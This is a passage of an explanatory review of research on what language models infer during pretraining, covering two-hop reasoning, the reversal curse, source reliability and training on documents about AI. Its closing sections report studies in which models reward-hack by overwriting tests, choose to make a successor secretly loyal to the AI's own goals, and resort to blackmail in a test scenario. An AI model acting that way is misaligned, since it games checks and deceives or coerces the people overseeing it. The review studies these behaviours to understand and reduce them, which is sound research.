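Children learn to form questions such as "Will the man who did read the book leave?", in which "will" moves to the front and "did" stays where it is. They rarely hear sentences that rule out the simpler method of moving the first auxiliary verb. In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) trained models on 10 to 50 million words of mostly transcribed speech, roughly what a child might hear by age five.

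Transformers trained without direct evidence scored 54% to 56% on such questions, where guessing would score 50%. Those trained with the direct evidence put back at its natural rate scored 53% to 55%. The small difference between the two corpora doesn't show that indirect evidence was enough here, because the models had hardly learned the rule from either. Even a model that counted runs of up to five words did slightly better, scoring 57% to 61% on the filtered corpora.

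The same comparison gives a better result for words like "himself". After training on 50 million words without direct evidence, transformers scored 65% and the word-counting model 43%, so short runs of words can't explain the transformers' success.

Indirect evidence can also teach models the wrong thing. In one theory, people learn to avoid "The magician disappeared the rabbit" by repeatedly hearing "made the rabbit disappear" where the shorter form would have fitted. *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization* (2026) compares models' predictions just before and just after training batches that contain the longer form. Training on the longer form seemed to encourage the error instead of discouraging it, perhaps because the models learned that the two forms are similar.

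### Removing facts

In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model that learns a fact in English can use it in Persian. They used deletion to stop the model from learning the same fact from Persian text.

The researchers started with a 572-million-parameter model pretrained on English and continued its pretraining on about 60 billion tokens of Persian web text. They added about 8 billion tokens of the original training material to keep it from forgetting English. They then tested the model on 500 facts, each linking a subject to an object, such as Albert Einstein to Princeton, where he died. For each fact, they gave the model five completed sentences and took the one it rated most probable as its answer. They chose the four wrong options to be similar to the right one, such as other cities in the same region.

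In one version of the Persian corpus, the researchers deleted every sentence that named both the subject and the object of a fact. In a stricter version, they deleted every sentence that named the subject, whether or not it named the object. As a control, they deleted a similar amount of text at random from sentences that named no fact's subject or object.

| Persian training text | Share of Persian text removed | Right in Persian, all 500 facts | Right in Persian, among facts wrong in English |
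|---|---|---|---|
| None (English model) | – | 26.0% | 24.1% |
| Full corpus | 0% | 46.6% | 32.1% |
| Without sentences naming subject and object | 0.6% | 40.0% | 30.1% |
| Without any sentence naming the subject | 8.5% | 32.4% | 24.4% |
| Without random sentences | 7.8% | 47.2% | 30.1% |

After training with the milder deletion, the model still got 200 of the 500 facts right in Persian, compared with 233 after training on the full corpus and 130 before any Persian training. Some of those answers could have come from English, so the researchers looked separately at the 236 facts that this model got wrong in English. It got 71 of them right in Persian, which is the 30.1% in the table.

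The Persian text could have supplied these answers in two main ways. The model might have inferred them from indirect evidence. For example, Einstein's job at the Institute for Advanced Study makes Princeton a more likely place of death. Or the text might still have stated the facts across neighbouring sentences, as in "Einstein spent his last years in America. He died in Princeton." Neither sentence names both Einstein and Princeton, so the filter would keep them, and a model that processes them together could learn the fact directly.

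Oji and colleagues favour the second explanation. When they deleted every sentence naming the subject, accuracy on facts the model got wrong in English fell to 24.4%, almost exactly the score of the model with no Persian training. The random deletion did not cause a similar drop in overall accuracy, so the loss did not come from having less text.

Leftover direct evidence could explain this result well, but so could inference, because the stricter filter also removes the sentence about the Institute for Advanced Study, which names Einstein. Deleting whole documents that name both the subject and the object, while keeping those that name only the subject, would better separate the two explanations.

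Leftover evidence is still the more likely explanation, since writers often replace names with pronouns and none of the results specifically supports inference. The 30.1% figure is also weaker evidence than it looks. The fall to 24.4%, from 71 correct answers out of 236 to 59 out of 242, could easily be chance. Even with the full corpus, the model got only 32.1% of the facts it missed in English right, so any filter had little Persian knowledge to remove from this group. The fall across all 500 facts, from 200 correct to 162, is more convincing.

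Some correct answers required no knowledge of the subject. When the researchers replaced the four close alternatives with random ones, the score of the model that had never seen the subjects' names in Persian rose from 32.4% to 42.4%. A Persian-sounding name suggests an Iranian city, which is enough to rule out Tokyo but not another city in Iran. The facts that survived filtering in the experiment by Sindlinger and colleagues may also reflect this kind of guessing.

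### Why rules are easier to infer than isolated facts

Nearly every English sentence has a subject and a verb, so learning how they agree slightly improves a model's predictions millions of times. Each of those sentences is also evidence for the agreement rule, so deleting one construction leaves many others that follow it. Similarly, if the counts of how often months appear together are deleted, the months can still be ordered by how often each appears with words like "ski" and "beach".

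Knowing where Einstein died helps a model make very few predictions, and knowing where thousands of other people died does not help it infer where he did. Most of the evidence, direct or indirect, is in sentences about Einstein, so a filter strict enough to remove all the direct evidence will tend to remove the indirect evidence too. Deletion is therefore a much less informative test for facts than for grammar. Facts that follow a shared pattern, such as the language of someone who lives in Paris, fall in between.

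An experiment with invented words shows the difference within grammar. In *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?*, Oba, Oseki and colleagues (2024) planted sentences about made-up words in a 16-million-word Wikipedia corpus and trained small models on it. If "wug" is a woman's name, for example, the model should prefer "wug has devoted herself" to "wug has devoted himself". The corpus included up to 100 sentences about the word that were identical to the test sentence, had the same structure with different words ("wug is painting herself"), or indicated the word's gender in another structure ("wug judges her work").

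Identical sentences generally worked as hints, and sentences with the same structure worked, more slowly, in about half of the seven phenomena tested. Hints in another structure mostly failed, even after 100 examples. Yet when the researchers used pronounceable invented nouns with ordinary plural endings, the models scored between 81% and 91% on three kinds of agreement without having seen the nouns before. The models could apply a rule about "-s" learned from the whole corpus, but they struggled to infer a hidden property of one word.

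### What small models can say about large ones

Dai and colleagues trained for up to 40 passes over fewer than 70 million tokens, which is far from large-scale pretraining. A success in a small model still shows that next-word prediction on ordinary text can produce the inference, but a failure is weaker evidence, since a larger model with more data might succeed. For example, GPT-2 has the same architecture as the larger transformers that Yang, Bisazza and colleagues trained, but it learned from 40 gigabytes of text and scored 79% on their question-formation test. However, nobody had removed the direct evidence from its corpus, so the improvement could have come from more examples of the construction itself.

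It is also uncertain whether large models learn from the same sentences as small ones. Dai and colleagues cite a finding by Khaddaj and others that changes to the training data affect small and large models in correlated ways. But the larger models Grosse and colleagues studied drew on less literal matches, so the indirect evidence that matters in a large model may be harder to recognise.

Filtering also becomes harder with scale. If a filter missed 300 examples of "a beautiful five days" in 100 million words, the same error rate would leave 30 million in ten trillion words. Larger models are better at memorising rare examples, so a success after filtering would be harder to interpret. Retraining takes a lot of compute even for tiny models. Dai and colleagues used about 5,700 H100 hours to train 275 models with 67 million weights each, and their budget would not have covered repeating the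 test on larger ones.

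## Combining facts learned from separate documents

A model could store facts from separate documents during pretraining and combine them only when someone asks. Suppose one web page names a restaurant's chef, and another reports that the same woman has moved abroad to open a bakery. A model that learned both facts might work out that the restaurant has lost its chef, even if nothing connected the two pages during training.

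Researchers test this ability with two-hop questions, such as "What element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died?" The first hop leads from Tesla to 86, and the second from 86 to radon. The number 86, which the question leaves out, is called the bridge. The model has to answer without writing any intermediate steps, because writing "Tesla died at 86" first would split the question into two easy lookups.

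Combining two stated facts is deduction, whereas inferring a chef's departure from forty reviews is induction. But a model's ability to do such deduction still bears on whether it infers hidden structure during pretraining. If models can combine stored facts as they answer, pretraining only has to store the hints, and the model may draw the conclusion later. Otherwise, a model that can report the chef's departure must have inferred it during training or been trained on text that stated it. Next-word prediction does little to directly reward connecting facts that never appear together, so we can't assume models have this ability.

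### Right answers without the second hop

To answer "Which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born?", a model can combine her birth year, 1984, with the fact that the United States hosted that year's Games. It could also answer correctly without using the year, since Johansson is American and her name appears on many pages with the name of the country. Or it could guess the United States because that is a common answer to many kinds of questions.

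Shortcuts like these spoiled many early two-hop tests. Balesni, Korbak and Evans review that work in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) and conclude that memorised answers can explain most but not all of the early successes. They also cite research that traced computation inside Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and found two-hop circuits running alongside shortcuts. A correct answer may therefore come from a two-hop circuit, a shortcut or both.

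In 2024, researchers built a test that excluded questions models could guess and questions whose subject and answer, such as Johansson and the United States, might have appeared together in training. The best models still answered about 80% of the questions for which they knew both separate facts when the bridge between those facts was a country, but only about 5% when it was a year. Models could evidently combine some facts, but they had no general ability to combine any two facts they knew.

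### Two invented facts

Balesni and colleagues avoided shortcuts by inventing the facts. In their data, for example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on 693 such pairs, always putting the two facts in separate documents. For 450 pairs, the training data also included the two-hop question and its answer, so that the models could learn to answer such questions. They then asked the models the two-hop questions for the other 243 pairs.

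All four models learned the individual facts and did well when they wrote out their steps, but scored no better than chance when they didn't. The two open models gave the right city no more probability than a city picked at random from the other answers, so they had not even partly combined the facts.

The models joined facts when both appeared in the same training document or when the prompt contained them. They could also join an invented fact to a real one. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B about 20 invented facts at a time, such as that a fictional person's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked who created that person's favourite language. The model answered about 20% of these questions correctly without writing out intermediate steps. It could recall the real fact only about 65% of the time, which limited its score. No web page links an invented person to the creator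 of Scala, so the correct answers are evidence of two-hop reasoning rather than memorisation.

Balesni and colleagues suspect that a model learns "Russ is married to Hay" in a form suited to outputting "Hay", not the form it needs to look up where Hay was born. They tried without success to fix this by forcing the first fact into earlier layers than the second, and by adding a training term that encouraged the model to represent Hay, the link between the two facts, in its middle layers.

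Later experiments support their suspicion. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, fine-tuned models to change one fact about a real person, such as their country of citizenship, and then asked two-hop questions that depended on it, such as who the head of state of that person's country is. The models recalled the new fact at least 97% of the time but answered only about 30% of the two-hop questions correctly. Before the change, they had answered 51% to 54% of the corresponding questions correctly.

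Shi examined the activations at the phrase that stood for the bridge, such as "the country of citizenship of Lena Hart". In 62% of questions, Qwen2.5's activations at the layer where the second hop finishes reading the bridge were still closer to the old country than to the new one. Shi then replaced these activations with those that the original model produces when it reads the new country's name in a neutral sentence. On a fill-in-the-blank version of the test, this raised the accuracy of the fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models from between 21% and 28% to about 55%, which indicates that the second hop still worked but fine-tuning had given it the wrong input.

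The same replacement worked in the original model, which had never learned the new fact, and gave 68% accuracy. This is also good evidence against shortcuts, because the answer followed a country that the researcher had put into the activations and that had no connection with the person in training.

Shi then added a term to the fine-tuning loss to pull the bridge's activations towards the model's own representation of the new country. With no two-hop examples in the training data, accuracy rose from about 30% to between 62% and 71%. On the half-invented questions from Balesni and colleagues, accuracy rose from 17% to 49% for Llama 3 8B.

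Fine-tuning experiments therefore understate what a model can do with facts it learned in pretraining. They also show that a model can state a fact without being able to use it in an inference. The hidden-city result was the opposite, because models used a location more reliably than they could name it. Facts learned in pretraining have a milder form of the problem. When Shi rewrote facts that Qwen2.5 already knew into the more usable form, without adding information, the model's accuracy on two-hop questions rose from 75% to 89%.

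### Facts that never appeared in a chain

Models trained from scratch also fail, so fine-tuning can't be the whole explanation. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on facts that each linked one symbol to another through a relation. The training data contained every fact on its own, but only some also appeared in two-hop questions. After long training, the model's success on new two-hop questions depended on the second fact.

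| First fact | Second fact | Accuracy on new two-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| Also seen in chains | Also seen in chains | Perfect |
| Seen only alone | Also seen in chains | Clear gains, late in training |
| Also seen in chains | Seen only alone | Near chance |
| Seen only alone | Seen only alone | Near chance |

Zhang and colleagues traced the failure to which layers learn to retrieve facts. In a two-hop question, the lower layers identify the bridge between the two facts, and the upper layers must use it to retrieve the second fact. But when the model learns a fact in isolation, the lower layers retrieve the answer, so the upper layers learn only to convert it into an output and not to retrieve that fact from an internal representation.

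This matches what Balesni and colleagues found. A natural fact has probably served as the second step of some chain in pretraining, whereas an invented second fact had only appeared alone. The account also predicts that a model should fail to join a natural first fact to a newly taught second one. Shi's results fit this prediction when the second fact was taught with AlphaEdit, an editing method that preserved nearly all the models' correct answers about the same relation for other people. Accuracy was only 2% to 12%. Ordinary fine-tuning gave 81% to 89%, but it preserved only 26% to 42% of those other answers, so the models may often have repeated the answer they had just been taught.

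Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, found a similar limit in ordinary English. They wrote biographies of 100,000 invented people, with details such as birthday, employer and closest friend, and trained models with 124 to 774 million weights from scratch. Everyone had an ordinary biography, but only some people also appeared in compositional text, which joined two facts about them. They then fine-tuned the pretrained models to answer questions.

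Models trained without any compositional text scored about 1% on questions such as "When was Zinedine's closest friend born?", even when they answered 97% of single-fact questions. When compositional text was included, the smallest model reached up to 76% on questions about people who appeared in that text but not in the two-hop fine-tuning questions. For everyone else, accuracy stayed at 1% to 2% in all nine tested mixtures of training text.

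Text that joined the facts without naming the friend raised two-hop accuracy for the exposed people to 54%, while text that named the friend left it at 2%. Text that named the friend did help when combined with text that didn't. Much of the web text that connects facts names the person in the middle, so it may teach a model less about joining facts than its quantity suggests.

The exposed models may not have learned to join facts at all. The compositional text covered the same people as the test questions, so the models may have partly recalled combinations already stated in the text. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the models learned associations with particular people rather than a reusable method. If so, their result is better evidence that models benefit from seeing combinations stated directly than that they can infer them.

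Models can more easily combine facts they have seen only separately when they can write out their steps. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining*, trained a small transformer on single facts and on written chains of reasoning that covered only some of those facts. Training on both worked better than training on either alone when the test chains required facts that no training chain had used. Writing out the steps puts the intermediate result that links two facts into text, so the model can look up the next fact in the form in which it learned it.

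### When separate documents share a training sequence

The term "separate documents" can also be misleading, because developers usually pack several documents into one long training sequence to save computation. If attention can cross the boundaries between them, the model may process two unrelated web pages together.

In *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities*, Prato, Sodhani and colleagues (2025) continued pretraining open models on Wikipedia articles, packing together articles that a benchmark listed under the same question. With Google's Gemma 2 2B and the larger of two batch sizes, packing articles in pairs raised accuracy on the benchmark from 60.1% to 65.7%. When the researchers blocked attention between articles, accuracy fell back to 60.3%, though with the smaller batch size about half of the gain remained.

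The arrangement of articles also had to vary. When the same articles stayed together in the same order throughout training, models did slightly worse than with no packing. This suggests that a model benefits from seeing a fact in several contexts, and that without this variety it may tie the fact to the neighbouring articles.

The experiment provides little evidence about two-hop reasoning without written steps, because the models wrote out the articles they recalled before answering. Its training data also grouped the articles needed for each question, which is much more helpful than the random packing used in ordinary pretraining, where no one has a list of the articles that future questions will need. Random packing would rarely put the page naming the chef beside the page about her bakery.

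### What frontier models can do

Recent frontier models are much better at two-hop questions on natural facts than the small models are on invented ones. A test from January 2026 combined facts in ways that few people would have written down, such as asking who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in the year found by adding the atomic number of technetium to 1900. Always guessing the most common answer would score below 5%.

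| Model | Two-hop questions | Three-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

The models gave no written reasoning, but the prompts for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro included the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. These numbers carried no information but gave the models more tokens over which to compute. Without them, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% and 18%, and Opus 4 scored 17% and 5%. All the models were at or near chance on four-hop questions. Gemini's reasoning can't be switched off completely, so there is a small chance that it sometimes used hidden reasoning, which would inflate its scores.

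Models are better at combining facts that they can look up in parallel. When the question asked for the sum of two facts, such as an element's atomic number and the age at which someone died, Gemini 3 Pro was right 89% of the time. With six facts, the typical total was nearly 300, and the model's answer was within 10 of the correct total 75% of the time. The restaurant reviews resemble this task more than a two-hop chain, because each review gives a separate hint and none depends on another. But the addition questions listed every fact that the model had to recall, whereas someone who asks whether the chef has quit doesn't list the forty reviews.

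GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model from 2026, can follow longer chains of facts. In one question, the model had to identify the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in his surname and name the element with that atomic number. Other versions of the question replaced "Belgrade" with longer and longer descriptions of the city. The table compares Astra with an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

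| Description of Belgrade | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Its name | 100% | 30% |
| The farthest-downstream capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Each figure comes from 20 or 50 attempts at a single question. The tester chose these questions because they were especially instructive, so the figures show Astra's range better than its average performance. But the tester made up many of the questions, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain the results.

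The improvement is part of a broader trend. Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measured how long people take on tasks that models get right half the time without written reasoning. That time has doubled roughly every year since 2019, reaching about three minutes for GPT-5.5. Their 43 benchmarks included mathematics and coding, so the result doesn't specifically measure how well models combine facts.

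### Does exposure explain the difference?

Frontier models may succeed where small models fail because they have already seen most natural facts in chains. The web contains many phrases like "the sixteenth state to join the union", and a page may go on to give that state's motto without repeating its name. The training data doesn't have to mention Tesla's age and radon together. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, it was enough for the second fact to have appeared as the second step of some other chain.

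Some of the evidence from frontier models fits this explanation. When the two-hop questions used better-known facts, Opus 4's accuracy rose from 31% to 52%. Well-known facts appear in more chains, but they also appear more often on their own, so a model may recall them more easily. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy, however, fell slightly, from 60% to 53%.

Exposure doesn't explain why Gemini 3 Pro did better when the prompt included a list of meaningless numbers. The numbers didn't change what the model had seen in training, so computation while answering must have been limiting its performance. Exposure also doesn't easily explain success on longer chains. In the experiment by Karmim and colleagues, three-hop accuracy stayed at 1% to 2% even for the exposed people, but Gemini 3 Pro answered a third of its three-hop questions.

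The small models may also have had too few weights to show the ability. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes models pretrained on up to a trillion tokens and tested on a very simple problem, with all the facts in the prompt. The prompt listed three people's birth years and, for each of three other people, which of the first three was born in the same year. The models had to give the birth year of one of the second three. Guessing among the three years would score 33%. Only the transformers with 8 billion weights did better, at about 50%, and most of that advantage disappeared when the researchers added 500 tokens of unrelated text. If models of this size can barely combine two facts in a prompt, the failure of a model with 774 million weights to combine facts stored in memory is weak evidence about frontier models.

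Karmim and colleagues argue that scale can't help, because more weights can't supply a missing training signal. But Zhang and colleagues found that it helps to pass the model's activations through the same layers twice, so that the layers that learned an isolated fact can also use it as the second step of a chain. With the same training data, this looped model succeeded on all four combinations, including those with facts it had never seen in a chain. Training on chained facts is therefore a requirement of particular designs rather than of next-word prediction in general.

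Astra is also a looped model, which could explain part of its advantage over Sol, although OpenAI attributes the improvement to greater general intelligence. The models differ in other ways too, and outsiders can't separate the effect of the loop from those of scale and data.

Ordinary transformers may still need to see a fact in a chain during training before they can combine it with others. The frontier tests can't rule this out because they used natural facts, which may well have appeared in chains. A clean test would be to plant invented facts in a large pretraining run, put only some of them in chains, and then ask the model two-hop questions about both groups. If the model could also combine the facts that never appeared in chains, then seeing them in chains would not be necessary at that scale.

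### Facts that work in only one direction

Models can also fail to use a single fact if the question reverses it. A model trained on "A is B" often can't complete "B is", a failure called the reversal curse. In 2023, researchers found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity child when given the parent only 33% of the time. A sentence that gives Tom Cruise's name before his mother's only trains the model to predict her name from his.

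Balesni and colleagues point out that researchers have found the reversal curse in models pretrained on natural or synthetic text, as well as in models fine-tuned on invented facts. A model can show the reversal curse and still be able to do the logic, since Gemini 1.5 Flash answered reversed questions well in the test by Lampinen and colleagues when the facts were in its prompt.

It is unclear how badly the reversal curse affects the newest models. They can often work around it by writing out likely candidates and checking each one, and the web states many famous facts in both directions. The original examples no longer test for it well, since Tom Cruise's mother now appears in many articles about the reversal curse. Steady progress on two-hop questions doesn't settle the matter either, because those questions can follow the direction in which the web usually states each fact.

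The direction of a question therefore matters when testing whether a model has inferred something. Reviews usually name the restaurant first and then describe the meal. A model that had inferred the chef's departure might answer correctly when asked about that restaurant, but fail to name it when asked which restaurant in town has lost its chef.

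## Inferring the traits of speakers, sources and AI systems

A reviewer's habits affect everything that person writes, whereas a chef's departure changes only a few words in forty reviews. Someone who exaggerates about the food will also exaggerate about the service and the parking, and probably about a hotel the next month. Traits such as honesty, expertise and political outlook are good candidates for latent variables that pretraining would pick up, because they affect much of what a person writes but few people state them.

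A model can do part of this inference from the current document alone. After two paragraphs of angry text in capital letters, it can predict more of the same, because the evidence is in its context window. It needs other documents to learn which traits go together, or what a particular writer or publication is like.

### Truthful and untruthful writers

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* that models learn to separate truth from falsehood by inferring what kind of source produced a text. Web text is rarely labelled as true or false, but truthful sources may share other features, such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts. A model could group these sources into a "persona". When a prompt resembled the persona's writing, the model would predict true statements, even on a topic the prompt's source had never written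 about.

The researchers tested Alpaca, a Llama model fine-tuned to follow instructions, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. A probe on the activations for the question alone predicted whether the answer would be truthful somewhat better than chance. The researchers think the probe may have detected the question's style or a false assumption in the question.

They then fine-tuned Alpaca on true answers to 80% of the questions and tested it on the rest. The questions covered largely unrelated topics. Learning that blood type doesn't affect personality, for example, doesn't help answer whether one day's weather reflects the climate. Truthful answers rose from 39% to 74% according to an automated grader, and from 32% to 58% according to stricter human graders. Fine-tuning on false answers lowered the automated score to 10%, and fine-tuning on ordinary trivia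 or search questions didn't raise it.

Some of the gain may have come from a quirk of TruthfulQA, where "no" is often the right answer. On 83 misconceptions from another source, truthful fine-tuning raised the score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error. Untruthful fine-tuning lowered it to 31%, which is more convincing evidence of a trait that carries over between topics. A fifth of the fine-tuning data worked as well as all of it, so fine-tuning probably just selected a trait the model already had. The experiment can't show whether Alpaca got that trait from pretraining or from its instruction training.

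Joshi and colleagues also trained small transformers from scratch on equations by invented "agents", which let them control the training data. Each operator had a true meaning and a false one. If the true meaning was addition and the false one subtraction, an agent might write that 3 and 2 make 5 or that they make 1. Every equation began with a token identifying its agent. Truthful agents used the true meaning about 90% of the time and untruthful agents about 10%, so knowing which kind of agent was writing would reduce a model's average prediction loss by about half a bit per equation.

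Some agents never appeared with the fourth of four operators. One of them, agent G, was truthful about the other three. When the training data also contained agents who were truthful about all four, the model predicted that G would be truthful about the fourth. When each of the other agents was truthful about a different pair of operators, the model predicted that G would be untruthful about the fourth, apparently because it copied the agent whose record most resembled G's.

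This is inductive out-of-context reasoning in a model trained only to predict the next token. No equation described G as truthful, and the test prompt contained only G's token and an unfinished equation. The task resembles the one in which Huang and colleagues' models filled in the language a Parisian speaks, with agents in place of people and operators in place of facts. It was also far easier than any comparable inference from web text, because the corpus contained only evidence about the agents, each agent had its own token, and the truthful ones agreed about almost everything.

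Just before the answer, probes could recover both the true result and the false one from the models much better than the result of an unrelated operation, whichever kind of agent was "writing". The agent's trait seemed to determine which of the two the models gave as their answer.

### Learning more from reliable sources

A source's reliability could also affect how much a model learns from it. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights on questions and answers about 4,000 famous people, replacing most of the names with meaningless aliases. Separate documents defined many of the aliases, using a random string of characters to mean "Define", followed by the alias and the real name, as in "xyz Cleopatra".

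One such string always introduced correct definitions. If it linked "xyz" to Cleopatra, the answers to questions about xyz fit Cleopatra. Another string always introduced incorrect definitions, so if it linked an alias to Socrates, the answers about that alias did not fit him. No document stated which string was reliable.

In a second stage, the researchers trained the model on definitions of new aliases, without any questions. When they asked about these aliases, the model did better on those introduced by the reliable string. The difference was small but consistent over 20 runs. Training loss in the second stage was essentially the same for both kinds of definition, so the model had no incentive to treat the strings differently. The model had inferred a source's reliability from many documents and applied it to new ones.

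A search for an encoded trait could miss this effect. When the model answered a question about an alias, a probe on its activations could not identify which string had introduced that alias. The trait probably had its effect earlier, on how much each definition changed the weights. In support of this, the researchers found that the gradient from a definition with the reliable string was more closely aligned with the gradients from questions about that alias, so an update on the definition would also improve the answers.

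Some of the details are harder to explain. When the researchers asked the model directly which person an alias stood for, definitions with a completely new string worked better than those with the reliable one, though this reversed when they combined the two stages. The model also relied too heavily on the strings when they correctly indicated reliability for 95% of the people, absorbing wrong definitions with the reliable string more than correct definitions with the unreliable one.

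The effect became noticeable in models with about a billion weights and grew with model size. It weakened with more examples in each training step, though so did performance in general. The researchers also found a weak effect in a tiny model trained from scratch on definitions that linked aliases to numbers, so the effect doesn't depend on earlier pretraining. But they had not tested it on the kind of data real language models learn from.

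A model would have to judge the reliability of real sources from cues such as style, because they don't begin each statement with a reliability code. *Formality is Favored* (2024) reports that models favour formal texts when they learn from data with conflicting facts. This would make sense if formal writers on the web are right more often, but a model with this preference would also be easier to mislead with a well-written hoax.

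### Documents about AI systems

The web also contains a lot of text about how AI systems behave, from research papers on deceptive models to novels about computers that turn on their makers. A model that has learned from this text and is then told it is an AI assistant might behave the way it has learned AIs behave.

Hu, Wright and colleagues tested this idea in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, a preliminary 2025 report from Anthropic. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, such as rewriting the test that checks one's code. The researchers used a language model to write two sets of documents, one describing Anthropic's Claude as prone to reward hacking and the other describing it as never doing so. Neither set contained a demonstration of reward hacking.

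Researchers continued training several pretrained models on documents about either a cheating Claude or an honest one, then gave the models tasks on which they could cheat. The largest model in the main series cheated 4.7% of the time before this training, 9.1% after the documents about a cheating Claude and 3.5% after those about an honest one. A separate Haiku model changed in a similar way, but two of the smaller models changed after training on only one of the two sets.

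The models could write out their reasoning before they acted, so they may have worked out part of the link between description and behaviour in that text. In the largest model, the share of responses that reasoned about how to get more reward rose from 0.5% to 7.3% after training on the documents about a cheating Claude. Realistic post-training, the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, removed almost all of the increase in the most serious behaviours, such as overwriting tests. Some smaller effects on milder behaviours remained.

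Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, moved the experiment into pretraining. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of mostly higher-quality text, a stage known as midtraining. The models differed mainly in their training text about AI. One had the natural amount. For another, the researchers filtered out most text about AI, along with negative portrayals of other intelligent non-human characters, which removed about 9% of the web text. Two more had all the natural text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs in high-stakes situations behaved well (for one model) or badly (for the other).

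The test consisted of 4,174 multiple-choice questions addressed to an AI. In one, the AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the AI's own. The researchers counted how often each model chose the misaligned option, the one that went against what its developers or users wanted. Of the questions, 2,671 came from articles about AI safety, and the invented documents covered situations like those in them. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching documents.

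| Training text about AI | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural amount | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Documents about misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Documents about aligned AIs added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

(The last column is for models told to be helpful, honest and harmless.)

The documents about aligned AIs had by far the largest effect, which also appeared on the textbook questions. After identical post-training, the model trained on these documents made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on natural text. The post-training was simpler than leading developers' and its safety data dealt mainly with misuse by people, so it was not a severe test of whether the effect lasts.

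The documents about misaligned AIs had a much weaker effect, and none on the textbook questions. After post-training, the model trained on them did better than the model trained on natural text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to correct in later training. When they added such documents only at the very end of training, the effect lasted through post-training, after which 43% of the model's choices were misaligned.

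Adding documents about aligned AIs only in the last 1% of training reduced the rate of misaligned choices before post-training to 1%, with only about a tenth as many tokens of these documents. The effect therefore seems to depend little on months of gradual exposure, and resembles what documents can do in fine-tuning.

The researchers could afford only one training run for each mixture. The gap between 45% and 9% is probably too large to be due to chance, but the six-point rise from the misaligned documents could be.

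In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a test of the same documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of its reasoning models. The researchers added the documents after pretraining, then trained the model in mathematics, coding and reasoning, without safety training. On the multiple-choice questions, the models still differed in the expected direction, though by less. On more realistic tests, in which the models chatted or worked as agents, those trained on documents about aligned AIs did not differ consistently from those trained on documents about misaligned AIs.

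On some of the chat tests, both did better than a model that had seen neither set. OpenAI suggests that documents about alignment may simply have made the topic more salient, however the AIs in them behaved. If the models had inferred that AIs have a general trait, such as honesty, it should have appeared in chat as well. Tice and colleagues' personality tests also suggest a fairly narrow effect, since their models differed minimally on the Big Five personality traits.

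In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found broader effects after training a model on documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, and stories about AIs that behave admirably. The rate of blackmail in a test scenario fell from 65% to 19%. They believe that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, Claude falls back on what pretraining taught it to expect of AIs. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

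That observation fits their explanation, but it doesn't show which pretraining text was responsible. Tice and colleagues' experiment is better evidence that ordinary web text about AI affects behaviour, because a model trained without that text made misaligned choices less often. But the filter removed explicit accounts of scheming AIs along with any subtler hints, so the result can't show that models inferred anything the text left unstated.

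### From descriptions to behaviour, and back

Imran and colleagues' study of out-of-context abduction uses invented chatbots, one of which, Pangolin, always replies in German. Abduction is inference from an observation to its most likely explanation. If a model has learned about Pangolin's habit and its own replies are in German, it can infer that it is probably Pangolin. It would be using deduction if it were told that it is Pangolin and concluded that it should reply in German. Induction would mean recognising the habit from German replies alone, with no description to match them to.

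The experiments on reward hacking and alignment mostly test deduction. The documents described what Claude or other AIs do, and the alignment questions identified the model as an AI. For each article question, Tice and colleagues had about 2,800 documents in which an AI faced a similar situation and chose the aligned option, with an explanation of why it rejected the alternative. The model had to apply these descriptions to its own choices and, for the textbook questions, extend them to new situations, but it did not have to discover a hidden trait.

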